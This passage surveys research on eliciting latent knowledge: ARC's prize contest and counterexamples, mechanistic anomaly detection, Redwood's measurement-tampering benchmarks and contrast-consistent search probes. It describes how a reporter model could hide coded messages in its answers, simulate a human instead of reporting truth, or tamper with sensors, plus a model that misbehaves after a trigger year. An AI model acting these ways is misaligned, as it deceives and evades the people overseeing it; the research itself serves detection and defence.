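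However, a reporter could hide coded messages in its answers, which is called steganography. It might encode information in its choice between phrasings with the same meaning, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Proposals that this simple strategy defeated got only an honourable mention. Better proposals limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent with each other. To defeat these, ARC had to assume that some facts could vary without contradicting any other answer, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Leaving out questions about the moon wouldn't be enough, because when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. ARC considered this a substantial assumption, so proposals that could be defeated only by making it won prizes.

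Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes a little. In one example, a robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and no viewer can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on abrupt changes would therefore favour the translator, if training could tell when the world has changed only a little. The distance between the predictor's activations is the obvious measure, but it might fail if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence while greatly changing what it describes.

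Several contestants proposed a third idea, which was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and a reporter for each that differs as little as possible from the one before. This resembles a hope that ARC found common among machine learning researchers, that a system made honest early in training may remain honest because keeping it honest takes only small updates. The first reporter might well be a direct translator, since its predictor is simple. In the counterexample, the predictor at some point adopts a second, quite different way of modelling the world and gives it a small weight. A direct translator now needs a new translation for that part, and if adding a human simulator is simpler, training may add that instead. The resulting reporter's honesty could depend on how the predictor happens to store a fact.

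ARC was less sure of its answer to a proposal to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state would contain enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage, so the reporter couldn't infer what a viewer would believe. ARC answered that a bad compressor could simulate a human viewer, list the possible worlds, and encode only which one is real in terms of the questions people might ask. But ARC conceded that the simplest version of this might not be computationally feasible, because it has to go through every possible world. The proposal does seem to make cheating harder, which ARC could not claim for most of the strategies in its own report.

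The submissions overlapped more than ARC expected. Most explored approaches it had already considered, although several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. The overlap could mean that the report had covered the natural ideas, or that its long list of worked examples had steered contestants towards similar ones, and the contest results don't show which.

### An argument in the comments

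One contestant disputed ARC's classification of a proposal that reversed the usual direction of the reporter. It trains a model to start from a question *Q* and an answer *A* and generate the predictor's state *z*. To answer a question about a new scene, it tries each possible answer and picks the one that maximises

*P*(*A* | *Q*) × *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

By Bayes' rule, this is the most probable answer given the question and the predictor's state. The contestant argued that honesty would be simpler here because, given the answer "a diamond", an honest model only has to generate the predictor's representation of a diamond, while a dishonest one would also have to work out which other scenes might lead a person to give that answer. A penalty on computation would discourage that extra work.

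Christiano at first confused the proposal with another submission, but then agreed that it looked more promising than the proposals that steganography defeats, and sketched a possible counterexample. In it, the model starts from the assumption that the person is right and that no hidden tampering occurs. If the model generates evidence of tampering before it generates what happened to the diamond, it may drop the assumption that the person is right, and so treat a stolen diamond as compatible with the answer "it's safe". He added that this wasn't yet a formal description.

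The public version of the game worked quite well in this exchange. A contestant challenged a verdict, and ARC had to give a different reason. Much also depended on a judge who had nearly two hundred proposals to read.

### What the explainers changed

Karnofsky wrote an introduction for people outside the field and called the contest the "ELK game". He warned that most players would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules, since ARC hadn't tested the report for clarity. He still recommended it as a way to learn some alignment theory, because making one move in a game is easier than facing an open research problem.

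Scott Alexander reached a different audience in July 2022, after the contest had closed, with *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. He starts with language models rather than the report's cameras. A model asked what happens when you break a mirror may answer "seven years of bad luck", yet call that a superstition if asked about it directly. He builds from this example to the human simulator.

Alexander covers three of the dozen or so strategies in the report. His account of the penalty on working with many predictors is easier to follow than ARC's. He compares it to testing a Chinese translator you suspect of making things up by playing them a recording in Klingon and seeing whether they "translate" that too.

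But he also changes the vault example so that people reward the security AI when they see a diamond at the end of a simulated robbery, and the AI learns to make them see one. This merges the predictor with the search that chooses plans, and so drops ARC's reason for thinking the predictor knows about a theft, which is that the predictor forecasts the footage correctly. A reader's summary on LessWrong made a similar change, describing the predictor as the AI whose job is to protect the diamond. One discussion group couldn't decide whether the robber was an outside enemy or a stand-in for the AI's own deception.

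### Is this the central problem?

Christiano and colleagues call ELK central to alignment, and many readers wondered how broad that claim was. Some asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and others asked how anyone would safely get a powerful predictor in the first place.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought ELK did not address the hard part. Alexander quotes his objection at length in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains. These abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human technology came from culture and not from genes. If so, further training might not correct the AI quickly enough. Its concepts might also change so much that the reporter can no longer read them. A reporter that kept up would itself have to be very capable, and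 people would need a reason to trust it through the same transition.

Soares's point about unreadable concepts is close to ontology mismatch, which ARC already treats as the central problem. A reporter that failed whenever the predictor's concepts became alien would not count as a solution, so Soares is partly predicting that ARC won't find a solution. His point about abilities from outside gradient descent is harder to answer. ARC asks for a training strategy that works however gradient descent shapes the model, and it isn't obvious that such a strategy would cover abilities the model later develops by itself.

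ARC argues that ELK is central because honest answers from an AI would help with many other problems. Karnofsky's example is asking an AI whether you have missed anything that would change your mind. That seems a good reason to want a solution, though it doesn't show that one would be found in time or keep working through the transition Soares describes.

Other critics objected to the worst-case standard. One commenter on the contest results argued that training data never fully determines what a model learns, so any solution must assume something about the model's structure. Requiring a method to work for every possible model, the commenter said, rules out such assumptions. A LessWrong reviewer would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk.

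Mark Xu said in April 2022 that, after about nine months of work, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and didn't expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a basic reason why the original couldn't be solved. This policy is reasonable for a small theory group, but less clearly right for everyone else.

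Contestants suggested adding more sensors, randomised sensors, or sensors that are harder to tamper with. ARC replied that it was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. One reader later disputed ARC's counterexample to a related idea, which was to ask the predictor what hypothetical sensors would show.

### Publishing on a forum

Later reviews on LessWrong were mostly admiring. One reviewer called the report among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, and praised how well it presented an old problem. Another, who had entered the contest after moving to Berkeley, remembered weekend retreats about ELK and people sharing strategies over lunch. This reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the report, and quite plausibly more than 500, but also complained that it was long and dense and gave too little context, and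 said it might have reduced independent thinking about alignment. A third reviewer gave up after a few pages and recommended Christiano's earlier essay on his research methodology instead.

Publishing on a forum drew quick responses. Nine weeks after the report appeared, ARC had 197 proposals to judge, and readers were checking details that a referee might have missed. One pointed out a sentence that seemed to name the human simulator when it should have named the direct translator, and another questioned a footnote about the correlations in a human simulator's answers.

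The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote the problem, supplied the counterexamples and judged the entries, so nobody independent of ARC decided whether a counterexample was good enough. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had no doubt made mistakes, which it didn't plan to correct for lack of time. It also warned that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value. In its summary, ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and left contestants to publish their own if they wished, so the public record covers the general ideas better than the individual proposals.

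A Google document is also awkward to cite because its authors can edit it at any time. Alexander refers his readers to strategies by page number, and those numbers will be wrong if an edit moves the strategies to other pages.

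## ARC's move to anomaly detection and the sensor-tampering datasets

ARC spent much of 2022 on the question it had favored most at the end of its report, which was why a reporter's answers are consistent. By November this had led Christiano to ask whether the diamond in the vault appears on camera for the usual reason, instead of looking for a translation from the predictor's concepts into human ones. He described the plan, which he had worked on with Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

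Suppose ARC has a set of scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and actually does. The predictor forecasts a specific pattern for these scenes. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, and the picture hardly changes from frame to frame. Something about the network's weights and the scenes must produce this pattern. If the predictor models physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

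If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the diamond's atoms didn't stay where they were. The picture looks right because the robber made something that reflects light like the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here the robber engineered a huge disturbance that left the arrangement unchanged. Christiano thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

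Anomaly detection avoids the problem of specifying the translation *T*, since nobody has to find the diamond among the predictor's variables. But people get only a warning that something is unusual, not an explanation of what happened.

### How the test would work

The proposed method, mechanistic anomaly detection, has five steps:

1. Collect trusted scenes in which tampering is absent or extremely rare.
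2. Find an explanation *π* of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond in them.
3. Choose a number *ε* larger than the share of those forecasts that could be due to tampering.
4. List the parts of *π* that still explain at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour on the trusted scenes.
5. Given a new scene with a safe-looking diamond, find the listed part that explains the forecast least well. If it fails to explain the forecast, flag the scene.

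Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this version looks for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way. It can therefore flag a scene that looks ordinary and not flag one that looks strange.

Steps 4 and 5 are cautious because nobody knows which parts of the explanation are bad. In an invented example, the diamond looks safe in 90% of the trusted scenes because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.5% because the vault stopped a thief, and in 0.5% because of tampering that nobody noticed. With *ε* at 1%, a set of reasons has to cover at least 99% of these scenes. "Nobody tried" and "thief stopped" together cover 99.5%, but they don't explain a new scene with tampering, so the method flags that scene. A new scene in which the vault stops a thief passes, because no set of reasons reaches 99% without "thief stopped".

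If thieves were rarer in the trusted scenes, "thief stopped" might also account for only 0.5% of cases. "Nobody tried" would then cover 99% by itself, and the method would flag successful defences as well as tampering. Christiano considers this a severe problem, because people want the vault's AI to find defences that nobody has used before.

He suggests fixing this by using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, as on an uneventful day, both read normally because the diamond is still there. If a thief has tampered with both, they agree because of the tampering. The method could therefore check whether the two readings have their usual common cause, whatever happened earlier. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

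### Explanations weaker than proofs

The plan depends on what counts as an explanation, and Christiano admitted that ARC had no adequate definition. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove that a network that models physics will keep diamonds in place. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is about finding a weaker kind of reasoning that gives a best guess, which later arguments can revise.

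Their basic rule is that if you know nothing about how *X* and *Y* are related, you estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages:

E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] × E[*Y*].

Twin primes, which differ by 2, are a good example. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability about 1/ln(10,000), or 0.109. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 0.109², or about 0.012. That gives roughly 1.2 pairs per hundred numbers.

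But the two events are related. A prime *x* of this size is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number and raises the estimate to about 2.4. A prime *x* also leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, *x* + 2 is a multiple of 3. So *x* + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, compared with a third of the time for a random number, which lowers the estimate to about 1.8. All the known corrections together bring it to roughly 1.6, about 30% above the first guess.

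A missed correlation can also make an estimate badly wrong. The same reasoning applied to *x* and *x* + 1 wrongly predicts that both are prime infinitely often, because it doesn't account for one of them always being even.

Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments like these and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimates should add up correctly, and an irrelevant argument shouldn't change them. One simple candidate returns the midpoint of whatever bounds people can prove. Suppose *A* and *B* are each either 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. This estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

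They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their main open problem is finding one that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. In the twin prime example, the argument about odd numbers moves the estimate from 1.2 to 2.4, further from 1.6. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors.

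### What happened to the plan

Even with a good definition, ARC would have to work out how to use explanations to flag anomalies, and how to find an explanation for a real network. Christiano thought finding one looked very hard and might be impossible. He was still optimistic, partly because his ideas for finding explanations seemed to fail only where gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even from correct labels. Any approach to ELK might fail in those cases.

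*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives another reason for hope. Gradient descent somehow learns when to replace separate facts, such as "apples fall down" and "pears fall down", with a general theory, so a similar search might find good explanations. But gradient descent has a loss that measures predictions against data, and ARC would need a comparable loss for explanations.

By 2025 ARC had the more concrete goal of estimating how often a model does something catastrophic, and doing so more efficiently than by running the model on random inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, ARC researcher Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take around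 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the events were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in all.

ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time. The explanation can be up to roughly the size of the network, and people don't have to be able to understand it. The estimator also has to work from the network's structure. If it tries a hundred inputs and the output is 1 every time, it can't treat the remaining outputs as 1 unless the explanation supports doing so.

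In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported a success in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple layered networks. ARC estimated the average output of wide MLPs with random weights without running them, and its estimates were more accurate than those from sampling. ARC compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder.

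Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the programme. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher giving his own view describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and he can't begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic. ARC also plans to watch networks as they train, because a finished network could be too scrambled to analyse. The obfuscated human simulator in the prize contest raised the same difficulty.

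Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding such explanations is practical. In a footnote, he says he still believes in defining training goals by the causes of regularities, as in the 2022 plan, but has spent little time on it recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. He writes in a comment under the post that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining its AlgZoo models (one of which has only 432 parameters) would be a huge milestone.

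### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at 50%. In the 2021 report, he also gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. He and his colleagues held different views, but as a group they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

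The move to anomaly detection changed what ARC worked on, and it came within the year. But it probably doesn't count as the major progress Christiano meant, because the report had already named the reasons for consistency as its most promising lead, and ARC still had no definition of an explanation. Christiano gave major progress only a 25% chance, so its apparent absence is weak evidence about his judgement. The group's optimism looks less justified, although ARC did have a clearer list of what it was missing.

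The 50% forecast is still unresolved, because ARC has found neither a solution nor a fundamental obstacle. The 10% forecast from 2026 is about whether ARC can finish a different programme in time, so it doesn't revise the earlier one.

### Redwood's datasets

Christiano thought anomaly detection was a better target for experiments than ELK, because anomaly detection was already hard with existing models, while hard cases of ELK didn't yet arise with them. One of his suggestions was a small grid world with a diamond, two cameras and a pressure plate.

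Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, built something similar in Python. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes short generated programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault, which is a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, after other code has ensured that the shine and description checks will pass. Redwood calls this a fake positive, because all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone.

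The trusted programs use only 29 action templates, none of which can cause tampering. The untrusted ones can also use 76 harder templates. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs in each version of the dataset, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The detection methods have access to the measurements but not the true labels.

Redwood made three other datasets with the same structure. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of the model that predicts whether all the measurements will be positive in untrusted examples.

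| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Measurements | Training examples | Trusted share | Model size (parameters) | Prediction AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, description | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | 350 million | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story really make its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 11% | 1.4 billion | 0.91 |
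| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | Three properties of a rewritten text | 5,313 | 25% | 7 billion | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 10% | 2 billion | 0.80 |

In the stories and text datasets, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" answers, so a detector there can only match GPT-4's judgement.

Redwood scored each detector by its AUROC at telling real positives from fake ones. Of the two simple baselines, one fine-tuned a model on the trusted examples, and the other used the confidence of a model trained to predict the measurements. Redwood also trained a model on the true labels to estimate how well a detector could do.

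The other methods mostly fit a linear probe to the activations of the measurement predictor:

- **Trusted probe:** train the probe on trusted examples only.
- **Evidence of tampering:** train it to recognise untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, which often means that someone tampered with only some of them.
- **Dirtiness:** train it to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look the strangest. This is the closest to ARC's idea.
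- **Concept erasure:** remove the direction in the activations that shows whether all measurements are positive, then train on trusted examples.

Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, left some untrusted examples out of the training for the overall prediction so that the model might learn to rely on the truth and ignore tampering.

Four methods beat the baselines on the diamond dataset, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. The main text says none comes close to the model trained on true labels, while a summary table says all four do. On the stories, looking for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and some training on trusted examples gave scores well below 0.5, so it ranked fake positives above real ones. Looking for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on text properties. The baselines did better than the new methods on function correctness.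 Roger and colleagues used the true labels to choose which methods to present in the main text, so the results may slightly overstate how well the methods work.

The diamond dataset has much in common with the SmartVault example. The model predicts the sensor readings well, so it probably represents some of the tampering. In the trusted examples, the diamond is present exactly when all the sensors are positive, so a probe could learn to detect either. A probe that learns the sensor readings is much like the human simulator.

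Redwood's datasets, however, have no human for the detector to simulate. The detector answers only one yes-or-no question, and Redwood wrote the tampering by hand instead of searching for plans that would fool it. A 350-million-parameter model that reads short Python programs is also unlikely to have concepts that programmers lack, so that dataset hardly tests ontology mismatch. Christiano had expected plain training to be enough in such toy problems, since a human simulator would have no obvious advantage. On Redwood's datasets, detectors trained only on trusted examples did much worse than the model trained on true labels, so a bad detector can be easy to learn even without that advantage.

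Later experiments on anomaly detection used models deliberately trained to make errors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that its detectors worked well on only some tasks.

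## Contrast-consistent search: the method and its results

Redwood's detectors learned from examples whose labels Redwood trusted. Several months earlier, in December 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains without labels. CCS searches a language model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2023, a large machine learning conference.

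"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" starts from much the same worry as ARC's report, that training on human text or human ratings can reward false answers. Larger models probably won't fix this, because the problem is in the training objective.

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. This holds even when nobody knows the answer, so the method doesn't need human labels. Burns and colleagues expect few other features of a model to be consistent in this way, and the method depends on their being right.

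### Building and normalizing a contrast pair

A contrast pair consists of two copies of the same question, completed with opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether the sentiment of the review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. One copy, *x*⁺, ends with the answer "positive", and the other, *x*⁻, ends with "negative". One of the two is true, and the researchers don't need to know which. Other datasets use answer pairs such as "yes" and "no" or "choice 1" and "choice 2".

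The researchers run the model on each copy and record its activations *h* at the end of the text, usually in the last layer. By that point the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer.

The two copies always end in different words, so a probe that detected only the last word would always give them opposite answers, and those answers would contain no information about the film. The researchers therefore normalize the two sets of copies separately, subtracting the average activation of all the *x*⁺ copies from each *x*⁺ and the average of all the *x*⁻ copies from each *x*⁻.

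Suppose one unit in the network has a baseline activation of 5 when the text ends in "positive" and 1 when it ends in "negative", and that a true statement adds 1 while a false one subtracts 1. The "positive" copies then have values of 6 or 4, and the "negative" copies 2 or 0. If half the reviews are positive, the averages are 5 and 1. Subtracting each group's average from its values leaves +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, regardless of the last word.

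If every review were positive, the averages would be 6 and 0, and subtracting them would leave zero everywhere, removing the information about truth along with the effect of the wording. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to prevent this. Balancing requires labels, although the probe's training doesn't use them.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this step as removing the most prominent difference within the pairs and warns that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

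The researchers also rescale the activations, which matters less. In the first version of the paper, Burns and colleagues described dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, but according to an unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, the released code rescaled whole vectors. The current version of the paper describes something closer to the code. The list also criticizes the code for normalizing the data before splitting it into training and test sets. This probably had little effect on the results, because the averages are computed without labels.

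### A loss without labels

The probe turns normalized activations into a probability that the statement is true:

*p*(*x*) = *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *σ* is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that give the lowest average loss over all the pairs. The loss for one pair is

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

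The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is the square of the smaller probability. If the probe gives 0.9 to the "yes" version and 0.2 to the "no" version, the consistency loss is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

| *p* of "yes" version | *p* of "no" version | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
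|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The consistency loss penalises a probe for accepting both answers or rejecting both. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that gives every answer a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss rules that out, but on its own it would allow a probe that rejects every answer. The total loss is low only when the probe gives one answer a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

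Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the one with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels. To answer a question, they average the two estimates of "yes":

½[*p*(*x*⁺) + 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)].

With 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as "yes", provided that a high score means "true".

### Which end means "true"

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, even though one probe gets every question right and the other gets every question wrong. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is true. The owner of a SmartVault could separate the scenes with a diamond from the scenes without one and still not know which group had the diamond.

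Burns and colleagues tried both ways of reading the probe on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels to make one binary choice. It also means that reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%, and that random guesses on 400 questions would score about 52% on average.

Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. Where the probe puts these combinations shows which group is which. This works only if the model can handle "and" and "or", and Burns and colleagues present it only as possible in principle. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're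 Lying, Mr. Model* (2023). In *CCS-Lib* (2025), a software package for such probes, Laurito, Belrose and colleagues report avoiding the ambiguity by learning how to rescale the probe's scores.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten public datasets. Two datasets cover the sentiment of reviews, two cover the topic of a text, two cover what follows from a passage, and two cover how a story or event continues. Of the other two, one contains yes-or-no questions and the other contains physical common-sense problems. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They worded each task in about nine ways.

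The researchers compared CCS with zero-shot answers, in which the model sees no worked examples and its answer is the option to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one option regardless of the question, so the researchers also calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until each option was chosen half the time. They fitted a linear probe using the correct labels as an upper limit. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and prompt wordings.

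| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions.

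The paper's main result is an average gain of 4 points over calibrated zero-shot answers. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from their sample of questions at 0.8 points at most, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. But most of it comes from T5, which improved by 12.7 points, while the other four models improved by less than 2 points on average. CCS also scores 12.5 points below the probe trained with labels, so it misses a good deal of usable information in the activations.

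On most models, CCS matched or beat the accuracy of the model's own answers, which is more impressive because it used neither those answers nor any labels in training. Burns and colleagues say beating this zero-shot accuracy wasn't their main goal.

CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the task. Its standard deviation across wordings averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. Some of this difference may come from the setup, since the researchers trained each probe on all the wordings of a dataset at once and normalized each wording separately.

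### Did the probe find more than the model's answers?

A probe with high accuracy might have learned something specific to one dataset, such as which label tends to be right. Burns and colleagues therefore trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. In most cases, accuracy stayed close to that of a probe trained on the test task. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, slightly better than CCS without transfer.

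This suggests that the models represent something common to correct answers about reviews, news topics and stories. The evidence is weaker if the researchers again chose whichever interpretation of the probe's output scored higher on each test set, as their general description implies. The same output could then mean "true" on one dataset and "false" on another without lowering the reported accuracy. The researchers also normalized each dataset separately, so using a probe on a new task requires a batch of unlabelled examples from that task.

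Another worry is that CCS merely recovers the answer the model was about to give. To test this, the researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put the sentiment label in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the last position should contain little information about the sentiment. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while a classifier based on the model's outputs reached 71.6%. For T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS also worked better on the middle layers than on the layers closest to the output. These results are good evidence that CCS can find information the output doesn't express well.

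### The misleading prefix

In the paper's most direct test of whether CCS can recover knowledge from a model that gives wrong answers, the researchers put absurd questions and answers before the real question. In these, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and the square root of banana is 42. The researchers hoped that models would imitate the bad answers while still representing the right ones internally.

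Of the six models, only UnifiedQA was much affected. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 3 points for T5, T0 and DeBERTa, and rose for RoBERTa and GPT-J. On DeBERTa, CCS accuracy fell more than zero-shot accuracy, by 3.1 points compared with 0.8.

Even for UnifiedQA, it isn't clear that the prefix made the model say things it "knew" to be false. A footnote in the paper reports that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the accuracy may have dropped just because the text was unusual. Burns and colleagues also found that many of the words UnifiedQA assigned the highest probability to after the prefix were numbers, like several of the prefix's answers. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix. But answering a question about a film with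 a number seems more like a sign of confusion than of dishonesty.

The result also depended on where the researchers read the activations. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The probe that kept its accuracy used the encoder's activations. With the decoder's, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for the zero-shot answers. The researchers had chosen whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss, so the choice didn't require labels.

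### A simpler variant

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the CCS loss. For each contrast pair, they subtracted the normalized activations of *x*⁻ from those of *x*⁺. They then found the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, and split the pairs into two groups by whether their projection onto it was positive or negative.

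It isn't obvious why this direction should have anything to do with truth. EleutherAI, an open research group that later built on the method, explains it with a standard identity. If *A* and *B* are the scores that a direction gives to the two versions, then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The variance is therefore large when the scores vary a lot and move in opposite directions. Suppose a direction gives +1 to true statements and −1 to false ones. The differences within pairs are then +2 or −2, with a variance of 4 if both are equally common. A direction that tracks the length of the review gives nearly the same score to both versions, so the differences are close to zero. Searching for high variance thus favors directions that are roughly negation-consistent, without explicitly requiring consistency. As in CCS, the sign is arbitrary, because the opposite direction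 is an equally valid principal component.

This variant averaged 70.1% on the five models, about a percentage point below CCS. Another version, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%. CCS sometimes did well even when trained on a single contrast pair, although the results varied widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is often a "salient" feature, meaning one that is easy to find in the activations. The results also suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and the normalization, which all three methods share, and relatively little from the particular loss.

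### What Burns and colleagues claimed

Burns and colleagues call their results an initial step towards finding what language models know, as distinct from what they say. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that their work "suggests" an outside source of truth may not be necessary. In the current version, they call it a proof of concept for that idea, a description that fits the evidence better.

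Burns and colleagues don't claim to have solved ARC's problem. They note that ARC treats ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem, whereas they treat eliciting knowledge as an empirical problem on which existing models allow progress. CCS works only if some direction in the activations separates true inputs from false ones. This requires a model that can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. They say it isn't clear when either condition holds.

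They also didn't test CCS on a model that was lying, because in 2022 they knew of no suitable experiment. They suggested that an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by deceiving each other, might still represent internally that it was lying, and they hoped that later work might detect this with a method like CCS.

The CCS accuracy figures measure agreement with the correct answers to questions that people could mostly answer themselves. A direction representing what a person would say could do about as well on these datasets as one representing what the model knew, and both would satisfy the consistency loss. The argument for CCS therefore still depended on the expectation that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later disputed this expectation by proving that arbitrary features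 can satisfy the loss.

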